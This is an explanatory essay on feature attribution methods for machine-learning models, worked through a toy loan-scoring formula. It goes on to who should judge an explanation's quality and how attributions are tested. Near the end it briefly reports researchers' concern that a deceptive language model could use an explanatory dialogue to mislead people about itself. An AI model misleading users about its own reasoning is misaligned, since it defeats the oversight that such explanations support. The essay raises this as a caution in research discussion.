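# Who judges whether an explanation of an AI system is good, and what feature attribution can explain

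## What is a feature attribution, and what is it supposed to explain?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. A model computes an output from a set of features. For example, it might compute a credit score from the figures on a loan application, or use the pixels of a photograph to compute the probability that it shows a dog. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to a single output. For an image, these numbers usually appear as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

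Feature attribution methods exist because most modern models are too big to read. A deep neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and a person who looked through them would learn almost nothing about why one application failed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the uses of these methods.

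In most cases, the people who receive an explanation have judged whether it is good, but researchers have begun to give that job to programs and language models instead. Whether these can do it depends partly on what a person or a program can learn from an attribution.

### A refused loan

Imagine a bank whose model reads two features: income, x₁, in tens of thousands of dollars a year, and years in the current job, x₂. The score is

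f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁

so income counts by itself, and counts for more the longer the applicant has been earning it. The bank lends at a score of 10 or above. An applicant with an income of 2 and 3 years in the job scores 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, and the bank turns her down. No real bank would use a model this small, but it is big enough to show most of the ways in which attribution methods differ.

She wants an explanation of one output, her own 8. A regulator might care more about the model's general behaviour, such as whether people who change jobs often can ever get a loan. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the same distinction about trust, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. It warns that a feature can matter a great deal to one prediction and hardly at all to the model's predictions overall, or the reverse.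 The methods below all explain single outputs.

Either way, a feature attribution explains the model rather than the world. A large score for income means that income contributed a lot to the output of the bank's formula, not that income makes people repay. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count confusing attribution with causation as a major source of misreading when the stakes are high.

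The person receiving the explanation might be the applicant, the loan officer who has to face her, or a developer looking for a bug, and the same list of scores will not suit all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a specialist may be able to read a small probabilistic network, while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. If hundreds of features contribute, nobody can take in the whole list, even if every score is accurate.

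Suppose the bank's letter tells her that she holds too many credit cards. She may well believe this because it sounds right, but the model doesn't use credit cards as an input. The letter has *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, but lacks *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It will produce convincing explanations of a model's decisions, but there is no guarantee that any of them matches how the model reached its decision. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the bank printed the model's formula in the letter, that would be perfectly faithful but might mean nothing to her.

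We can test understanding by showing the letter to a friend of hers and asking whether the bank would lend to someone with an income of 3 and 2 years in the job. (It would not, because the score is 9.) If the letter helps the friend get such cases right, it scores well on *simulatability*, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version of this test called forward simulation, in which people see only the input and the explanation and guess the model's decision.

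The applicant probably most wants *recourse*, meaning changes she could make that would alter the decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates two questions she is likely to have: why the bank rejected her, and what she can do to get the loan in future. A letter may describe the model accurately and be clear to her, but still not tell her what to do next.

### Scores from slopes

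The oldest of the main methods starts from the fact that a linear model more or less explains itself. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the size of a weight shows how much that feature matters. Deep networks are not linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates them, and its weights are the partial derivatives of the output, together known as the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

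Here φᵢ is the score of feature i. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps this way in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For each pixel, they took the absolute value of the derivative, or the largest such value across the colour channels if the image was in colour. The method is very fast because the whole map takes only one backward pass through the network. A small change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot.

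For the refused application, the derivatives are x₂ + 1 = 4 for income and x₁ = 2 for years. Another unit of income would add 4 points, and another year would add 2.

That is a statement about sensitivity, and it is easy to mistake for a statement about contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a pair of investments. Each dollar in the first grows to $1.05 over ten years, and each dollar in the second grows to $10. Going by the gradient, the next dollar belongs in the second. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $105,000 from the first and only $10,000 from the second. To ask where the money came from, one has to multiply each slope by the amount:

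φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is *gradient times input*. In a linear model it recovers exactly the terms of the sum. At the bank it gives 2 × 4 = 8 for income and 3 × 2 = 6 for years. These add up to 14, but the applicant's score is only 8. The total is too high because the formula contains a product, and the method credits the whole product to each feature.

The slope can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both assign that input zero, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Such flat stretches are common in neural networks.

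### Scores from taking features away

*Occlusion* avoids slopes altogether. It removes a feature, runs the model again and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

The replacement value x′ᵢ comes from a *baseline*, the reference input against which the method measures a feature's contribution. This replacement technique goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and watched the classifier's output. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply. In one picture the top label became "tennis ball", because the photograph also contained a ball.

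With a baseline of (0, 0), setting income to zero takes the applicant's score from 8 to 0, and setting years to zero takes it from 8 to 2. The attributions are therefore (8, 6), the same as for gradient times input, and they overshoot for the same reason, because removing either factor removes the whole product. Occlusion requires running the model again for every feature, and on images the result also depends on the patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches bring out the main subject of the picture. A grey square can also create visual artefacts, so *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions filling the gap with generated image content instead.

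*Shapley values* deal with the double counting. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For attribution the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Put the features in some order, start from the baseline, switch them one at a time to their actual values, and credit each with the change it brings. Then average over all the orders. Written out for d features, this is

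φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

The bank's two features can be added in two orders. If income comes first, the score goes from 0 to 2 and then to 8, so income gets 2 and years get 6. If years come first, the score stays at 0 and then rises to 8, so years get 0 and income gets 8. Income's average is therefore 5 and years' average is 3, which add up to the full score of 8.

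Shapley values become impractical to compute exactly when there are many features. Twenty features already form more than a million subsets, so in practice software estimates the values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known framework, along with several ways to approximate them.

*Integrated Gradients*, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, goes back to slopes but collects them along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Draw a straight line between the two, take the derivative at each point on it, average, and multiply by the distance the feature has travelled:

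φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A computer can approximate the integral well enough with between 20 and 300 steps. The score now counts changes in the output earlier on the line, even if the function is flat near the input. For the function on which the gradient failed, the feature now gets the correct score of 1.

For the loan, the line runs through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative for income is 3α + 1, which averages 2.5, so income gets 2 × 2.5 = 5. The derivative for years is 2α, which averages 1, so years gets 3 × 1 = 3. The result, (5, 3), matches the Shapley values because the bank's formula is linear in each feature taken by itself. For other functions, the two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Because x₁ is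 always the smaller number on the straight line, Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values split the credit in half. They admit that preferring one of these answers to the other seems somewhat subjective.

### Scores from a simpler model, and from inside the network

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. It treats the model as a sealed box and fits a small linear model to its behaviour around one input. First it cuts the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies of the input with random pieces missing, runs the real model on each, and weights every copy by how close it is to the original. Then it looks for the linear model g that minimises

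Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of zeros and ones recording which pieces are present in it, and π(z) is its weight, which shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. A cap on the number of pieces keeps the result short. The weights of g are the scores.

The analyst chooses how quickly π shrinks, and the choice can change the answer. The loan application has four on-off versions, with scores of 0, 2, 0 and 8. A linear model with an intercept, fitted to all four with a version's weight halved for each missing feature, gives attributions of (6, 4). Equal weights give (5, 3). As the multiplier for each missing feature falls from one half toward zero, the attributions approach (8, 6), the answer from occlusion. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting, different from those LIME uses, under which this kind of regression returns the Shapley values exactly.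 Their general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, uses this weighting. The choice of pieces also limits what the method can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of patches cannot explain such a model, since the tone is everywhere.

Grad-CAM works only on models that process images through convolutional layers. Such a layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last of these layers, on the reasoning that it combines fairly abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, with a rough sense of place. The method first averages the gradient of the class score y over each map Aᵏ, which has Z cells, to get a weight for that map:

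αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ (summed over the cells of the map)

It then adds up the maps with those weights and sets everything negative to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in two of the networks discussed in the Grad-CAM paper, which software stretches to cover the picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights only the cat. The simple bank model has no such grid, so Grad-CAM can't be applied to it.

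### Completeness and linearity

The scores at the bank, with a baseline of zero where the method needs one, are these:

| Method | Income | Years | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | How fast the output rises with each feature, starting from here |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 6 | What each feature would be worth if its present slope held all the way from zero |
| Occlusion | 8 | 6 | How much output disappears when one feature alone goes to zero |
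| Shapley values | 5 | 3 | What each feature adds on average, over all orders of arrival |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 3 | What each feature adds as all of them grow from zero together |
| LIME, halving weights | 6 | 4 | The slopes of the best simple approximation near this input |

None of these rows contains a mistake. Unlike the rest, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy *completeness*, which means that their scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline.

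φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Other papers call this property efficiency, local accuracy or summation to delta. It holds for Shapley values because the changes along any one order must add up to the difference between the baseline's output and the actual one, and it holds for Integrated Gradients by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The property is most appealing when the number itself matters. Sundararajan and colleagues have in mind something like an insurance premium, where the customer may want to see what each part of the bill is for.

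*Linearity* concerns combinations of models. If a third model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs:

φ(a·f + b·g) = a·φ(f) + b·φ(g)

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models combined by voting, where the attribution for the combined output should follow from the attributions for the individual models. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" for a different condition, which is that when features do not interact in a model, each feature's score should depend only on that feature's part of the model.

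Linearity also explains the numbers in the table. The bank's formula is the sum of x₁ and x₁x₂. The first term contributes 2, all from income. The second contributes 6, which Shapley values divide equally between the two features, so the total is (2, 0) + (3, 3) = (5, 3). Occlusion is also linear, but it assigns the full 6 to each feature, giving (2, 0) + (6, 6) = (8, 6).

Nearly all of the disagreement between attribution methods would disappear if the model were a plain weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues prove that with a zero baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion agree on linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) extends this idea to smooth models in general. If a method is complete and linear and gives nothing to features the model ignores, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline,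 plus a remainder. Under a mild continuity condition on the method, the remainder has an upper bound that grows with the model's curvature. The methods therefore disagree over how to divide the joint effects of features, which a single number per feature cannot record separately.

### The baseline is part of the question

Suppose the baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), which represents an imaginary applicant with the same income who has only just started the job. That person scores 2, so there are 6 points to explain, and all of them must come from years in the job because the incomes are equal. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (0, 6). Changing the baseline has turned income from the most important feature into an irrelevant one, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

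Neither baseline is much use to someone who wants to know why the bank turned her down. The scores (5, 3) explain why she got 8 instead of 0, but she needs to know why she got 8 instead of 10 or more. To explain the refusal, a better baseline is an applicant who got the loan, such as one with an income of 3 and 4 years in the job, who scores 15. Against that baseline, both methods give −4.5 for income and −2.5 for years, which together account for the 7-point difference between the two applicants.

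The usual baseline for images is an all-black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues defend as a natural neutral point for object recognition. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pixel that is already black scores zero even if the model depends on its being black.

The baseline can also be a whole distribution of inputs, such as all past applicants. Completeness then means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output. But it becomes less clear what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) discuss several answers in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. One is to fill in the missing features with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the known features. This gives *marginal* Shapley values, and it can involve running the model on people who could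 not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job. The other main option is to average only over applicants who share the known features. This gives *conditional* Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee used in their definition of SHAP. These stay closer to real people, but they can give a score to a feature the model doesn't use. If homeowners tend to earn more, home ownership can receive a score from a model that uses only income, because knowing that someone owns a home changes the income one should expect.

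People often justify using Shapley values by citing a theorem that they are the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity and two further conditions: interchangeable features get equal scores, and features that make no difference get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the theorem applies only once somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Since the options give very different results, they consider the uniqueness meaningless in practice. Usage also varies. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP uses the marginal one by default. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" for the same refusal may have computed different quantities, and a reader who is not told the baseline can easily be misled.

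### Counterfactual explanations

Explanations can take forms other than attribution. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) mentions explaining by example and by surrogate model. The main alternative is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a different input that would have led to a different decision, usually the closest one available. It contains no scores. The refused applicant would read that she would have got the loan with an income of $25,000 instead of $20,000, or with four years in the job instead of three. Both statements are true of the model, because each change brings her to exactly 10.

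She could not have worked that out from the scores 5 and 3. The gradient would have been enough, since she was 2 points short and each unit of income adds 4, but only because the bank's formula happens to be linear in each feature.

A counterfactual can explain why an application failed without telling the applicant what to do about it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner whose bank rejects his application for a renovation loan. Saying that he would have needed $10,000 more income explains why he was rejected. To improve his chances, he needs to know something he could do, such as extending the term of his mortgage from 10 years to 20. For the applicant at the two-feature bank, another year in the job may be easier to get than another $5,000 of pay, unless her employer is about to close. Nothing in the model determines which of the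 two should go in the letter.

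## By whose standard is an explanation good?

The bank could write to the applicant about her income or her years in the job, or it could just print the scores (5, 3). None of these letters would be false, but calling one better than the others requires a standard, and people who study explanation don't agree on one. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) consider the search for a good explanation an ill-defined problem, because what counts as good depends on the recipient, their goal and the circumstances.

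Their examples of bad explanations in credit scoring fail by several different standards. A rejection letter may cite "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it, or give SHAP values to an applicant with no technical training. A list of the hundred most important features is little help to an applicant who only needed to know that another $200 of income would have got her the loan.

### What the recipient understands

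For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science judged explanations without considering the audience. Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, two of the most influential, thought of explanation as a relation between a true account and the fact it accounts for. According to Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, they regarded anyone's understanding of an explanation as a psychological by-product. Tae Wan Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, imagines a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him the latest paper on chromosome 21. On the traditional view, the boy now has the correct explanation, and his inability to read it doesn't count against it.

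*Pragmatic* theories define an explanation by reference to its audience, as a good answer for one person to give another. The mild claim is that different people ask different questions, which Hempel could have accepted. The radical claim is that even for a fixed question, whether an answer explains anything depends on the interests of whoever asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reads Bas van Fraassen as making the radical claim. In van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), a guest on a terrace asks why a nearby tower must have such a long shadow. Normally the tower's height explains the shadow. But the builder chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace, so in this case the shadow explains the height.

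Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that such a theory lets anything count as an explanation unless it limits what may count. They argued that adding limits reintroduces an objective standard. I think the mild claim is enough for the bank's case, where the applicant and the regulator ask different questions and each question has right and wrong answers about the model.

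In computer science, the case for judging explanations by the audience's standard owes most to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences. Miller found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, a useful answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Saying that it has no stinger would not help, because beetles do not have one either. Choosing a baseline for an attribution is much the same as choosing what comes after "rather than". Miller also found that people expect to hear only one or two of the many causes, that they find causes more satisfying than statistics, and that a good explainer adjusts to what the listener already believes.

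He complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own sense of a good explanation, and that the people who understand the models best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Páez adds that this gap between experts and laypeople will not close with time. A physics student can become an expert, but nobody expects a parole officer who uses an opaque model to become a computer scientist.

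Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as insights that lead to understanding. A small decision tree explains a prediction to someone who knows how to follow the branches, but a huge one does not, even though every branch is visible. Although the quality of an explanation depends on the reader under this definition, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, point out that similar people tend to respond to an explanation in similar ways. The bank could therefore test its letter on a sample of applicants and learn something about how the rest would respond.

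### Whether it is true of the model

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Schuff and colleagues point out that an explanation would be just as plausible if the model were replaced with one that reaches its decisions differently.

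Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is good either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier that comes with heat maps over the words. The maps highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the maps that highlight content words more, so they accept right answers more often and do better at their task, even though none of the maps explain what the classifier did.

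Even useful maps can be a problem if they don't reflect how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Making truth the only test is a problem because a completely true account of a large network is as unreadable as the network. *iLLuMinaTE (2024)*, which uses theories of explanation to design feedback for students, describes a philosophical dispute between realists, who hold that a radically false statement can never be part of an explanation, and pragmatists, who hold that it can. Páez sides with philosophers who allow some falsehood, since scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that nobody believes are exactly true.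 Kim gives the example of a picture for small children that shows humans descending from apes, although both descend from a common ancestor that was not an ape.

Jacovi and Goldberg concede that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers can say when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. A test can measure how far an explanation departs from the model without relying on human opinion, but someone still has to decide how much departure to tolerate, which depends on what the explanation is for.

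### What it is for

Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, judges explanations solely by how well they serve a purpose. Suppose a company goes bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough, so both explanations are valid. The tax explanation is more useful to a local politician who wants to prevent the next bankruptcy, because he can lower taxes but can't change the management. A shareholder in another company, in a state with low taxes, learns more from the explanation about bad management. Programs were already judging explanations in this way more than thirty years ago. Leake's program, ACCEPTER, checked whether explanations of surprising events in news stories contained the information a particular goal required.

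An explanation's purpose is distinct from its recipient, because one person can have several purposes. The applicant may want to reapply, challenge the decision, or find out whether the bank discriminated against her. Martens and colleagues list purposes that include getting people to accept a system and exposing its mistakes, and these can conflict. For example, a letter that reassures every refused applicant will greatly increase acceptance of the system but may hide its mistakes.

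The explainer has purposes too. Leake cites a scene from the film *Breaking Away* in which a used car dies during a test drive. The salesman, who wants to sell the car, says he must have put in expensive gas by mistake, and this car hates expensive gas. Kim has a similar worry about medicine, where one could hypnotise oncologists if the only goal were to make more of them trust a diagnostic system. A dishonest explainer can also mislead without lying. In one of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with more income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that being a man would also have been enough.

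A test of faithfulness would rule out the salesman's explanation but not the bank's letter, which is true but incomplete. To object to the letter, we have to say that the woman's purposes matter more than the bank's, and we can't establish that by examining the model or measuring her understanding.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that we need explanations of a system when we can't write down everything we want from it. A bank may want its model to be fair, for instance, without being able to list in advance every way it might be unfair. We don't need explanations from machines that sort mail by postal code, because we have tested them thoroughly and know what we want from them. Doshi-Velez and Kim also classify evaluations of explanations by how close each comes to real use.

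*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and count the errors. For the bank, this might mean following refused applicants to see how many qualify the next time they apply. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a demanding comparison with explanations written by people. Such studies are slow and expensive.

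*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can replace specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, take a test of simulatability, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a computed score, called a proxy metric, in place of human evaluation. One such metric is the number of features in the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or score being used. It can also make sense when a method is too immature to justify a human study, or when such a study would be unethical. A program can quickly rank thousands of explanations by length, but the ranking reflects their quality only if people understand shorter explanations better.

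"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" leaves open which proxies suit which applications. One idea is to build a table with real tasks in the rows, explanation methods in the columns, and each method's measured performance in the cells. Machine learning could then be used to look for the factors that make a method succeed. Filling in the cells would require a great many application-grounded studies.

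Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose that algorithms do most of the testing of the part of a system that extracts information from a model, and that user studies test how the system presents that information. This is sensible because either part can fail while the other works. The bank's software might compute (5, 3) correctly and then display it in a chart that users misread.

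### The argument against delegation

The recipient's standard leads to an argument that no machine can take over the judgement:

1. An explanation aims at understanding.
2. Understanding is a fact about the recipient.
3. So any judge other than the recipient measures an explanation's success only by proxy.

The first premise is too broad. Whether the model uses "employment stability" doesn't depend on anyone's understanding, and an engineer or a program can look it up. Sokol and Flach mention that the recipient of an explanation may be another algorithm, which needs no understanding in the ordinary sense. But the bank's letter is for a person, and at least one of its aims should be understanding, so the argument can still apply to it.

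The second premise is true, but it is easy to infer too much from it, because someone else can know a fact about me better than I do. A nurse with a cuff, for example, knows my blood pressure better than I do. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, observes that scientists and laypeople alike take the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. That feeling can be an illusion. Sokol and Flach cite the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The belief tends to weaken when they have to explain the thing aloud. If recipients misjudge their own understanding, as experiments suggest they often do, then the applicant's "yes, that's clear" is also a proxy for understanding.

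Kim describes a boy whose mother, a climate scientist, tells him the planet has warmed because of greenhouse gases. He says he understands, but if she asks him why, he can only repeat her words. She would learn more about whether he understands by asking what would have happened if the gases had not increased. Philosophers can accept this kind of test even if they disagree about the nature of understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* contrasts Trout, who treats understanding as an objective property of a person, with Henk de Regt, who thinks it varies with context. It notes that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions.

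Kim builds his "grasp-ability test" on this. The recipient must be able to answer relevant what-if questions, the explanation must be reasonably accurate, and the right answers must not come from luck. The accuracy condition rules out hypnosis. To rule out luck, the examiner asks several questions, because someone who guesses at five yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

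We could ask the loan applicant, as we asked her friend, whether someone with a different income and length of time in the job would get the loan. A program can write such questions and grade her answers by running the model. But it can't take the test for her, because the test is meant to show what she has learned.

So the reply about misjudgement doesn't rescue the machine judge, but it does change the argument's conclusion. Every judge works by proxy, including the recipient, and the practical question is which proxy follows real understanding most closely. Her answers to a quiz are probably better evidence than her opinion of the letter. A language model's guess at what she would answer is one step further away, and whether it is any good is something to find out by comparing it with the answers of people like her. (If the bank only wants satisfied customers, on the other hand, her saying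 that she is satisfied comes close to settling it.)

### Setting the standard, applying it and answering for it

When people ask whether a machine can determine the quality of an explanation, "determine" may mean setting the criterion, for instance that a letter is good if most applicants can pass a quiz after reading it. It may also mean applying the criterion to a particular letter, or taking responsibility for the verdict if the letter turns out to have misled people.

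Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field. He compares it to the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, which is a convention scientists agreed on. Regulators would still choose the minimum even if a program marked every quiz. They would be responsible if it were too low, and the bank would be responsible if it sent out letters that scored below it.

In practice, it is easy to confuse choosing a criterion with applying it. A bank that buys software to score its letters by length has adopted the criterion that shorter is better, perhaps without anyone there having thought about it. Similarly, a program might discover what makes explanations work from Doshi-Velez and Kim's table of tasks and methods, but people must first decide which tasks belong in the table and what counts as doing well at them.

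Responsibility is the easiest of the three to lose. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability", in which people don't scrutinize the reasons for a decision because an explanation has been given. Approving explanations automatically could make this worse. The law partly determines who must answer for a decision, but a program can't be held responsible, because it faces no consequences when it is wrong.

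### When the explanation is a conversation

The explanations discussed so far have been fixed, such as a letter or a heat map that can be shown to a hundred people. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) recounts a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that the answer depended on what the interviewer already knew, and that any answer could raise new questions. The paper reserves the highest of its five levels of explanation for systems that both know something about the recipient and can hold a dialogue.

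Large language models can hold a conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should help people understand it much as a teacher would. (This is Been Kim, of the three levels.) In *agentic interpretability*, the model takes the initiative over many turns and learns what the user knows and where she is confused, while she comes to understand the model better. They contrast this with *inspective* methods, which open the model up and produce something everyone can look at, such as highlighted pixels.

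One of their imagined uses is teaching chess. A program that plays better than any human might have strategic concepts that we have no words for. It could talk with a grandmaster, detect that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and set her puzzles just beyond what she can do alone.

Evaluation is hard when the user's replies help to produce the explanation, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". In an ordinary study, researchers can give two groups different letters and compare the results. Here, if one grandmaster asks about pawns and another about rooks, they get different explanations from the same method, and the model's answers may also change with small differences in wording. This makes it difficult to repeat a study, or to tell whether a good result came from the method or from a clever user. Functionally-grounded evaluation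 hardly applies, because without the user's replies there is no explanation to score.

Kim and colleagues think it is impossible to measure the two mental pictures directly, so they too use proxies. Suppose the user wants to learn which responses the model rates as good. After the conversation, she predicts the model's rating of each of several new responses, and her score is how often she is right. If nobody can query the concept, as may happen with an unfamiliar chess strategy, researchers could check whether her chess rating improves. If she instead wants to improve the model, they can compare its performance before and after the changes she makes with its help. They acknowledge the objection that this last comparison only measures model improvement, which other methods might achieve without teaching anybody anything.

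They would also have language models stand in for users during development, because human studies are expensive and hard to replicate. These *simulated users*, models prompted to respond as a particular kind of person would, could give quick, cheap feedback. The final aim is still to teach real people, and a method tuned only on simulated users might teach language models very well without teaching people well.

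A model can be a good teacher and still be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues note that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead. They think inspective methods may be the better choice for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining inspection with conversation, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the model while it talks, ask it to explain what has changed, and compare its account with what they had done.

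## How can an attribution be tested against the model it describes?

Anyone can check an attribution of the two-feature bank against its formula, but the six methods still gave four different answers, none of them wrong. A deep network has no readable formula to check against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers would not need to estimate which features matter to a network if they already knew.

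Researchers test attributions indirectly. One test randomizes the model's weights and checks whether the attribution changes. Another deletes the features with the highest scores and checks whether the output falls. A third trains a model to depend on a chosen feature and checks whether the attribution method finds it. Programs can run all of these tests without anyone judging whether an explanation seems good, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg wanted for faithfulness. But each test assumes something about how a faithful attribution would behave, and that assumption can be wrong.

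### Scrambling the model

If the bank replaces its formula with −x₁x₂ + 2x₁, the refused applicant's Shapley values change from (5, 3) to (1, −3), as they should, because a different model is now scoring her. A form letter that the bank sends to everyone would stay the same, which would prove that it doesn't describe the formula.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model they are meant to explain. They began with Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the input, and at each stage compared the new map for a photograph with the original.

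The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave practically the same map whether the network's weights were trained or random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. An engineer can't use such maps to debug a network's weights, because the weights barely affect the maps.

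Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a more confusing result. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value (or its distance from the baseline), so part of the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the weights are.

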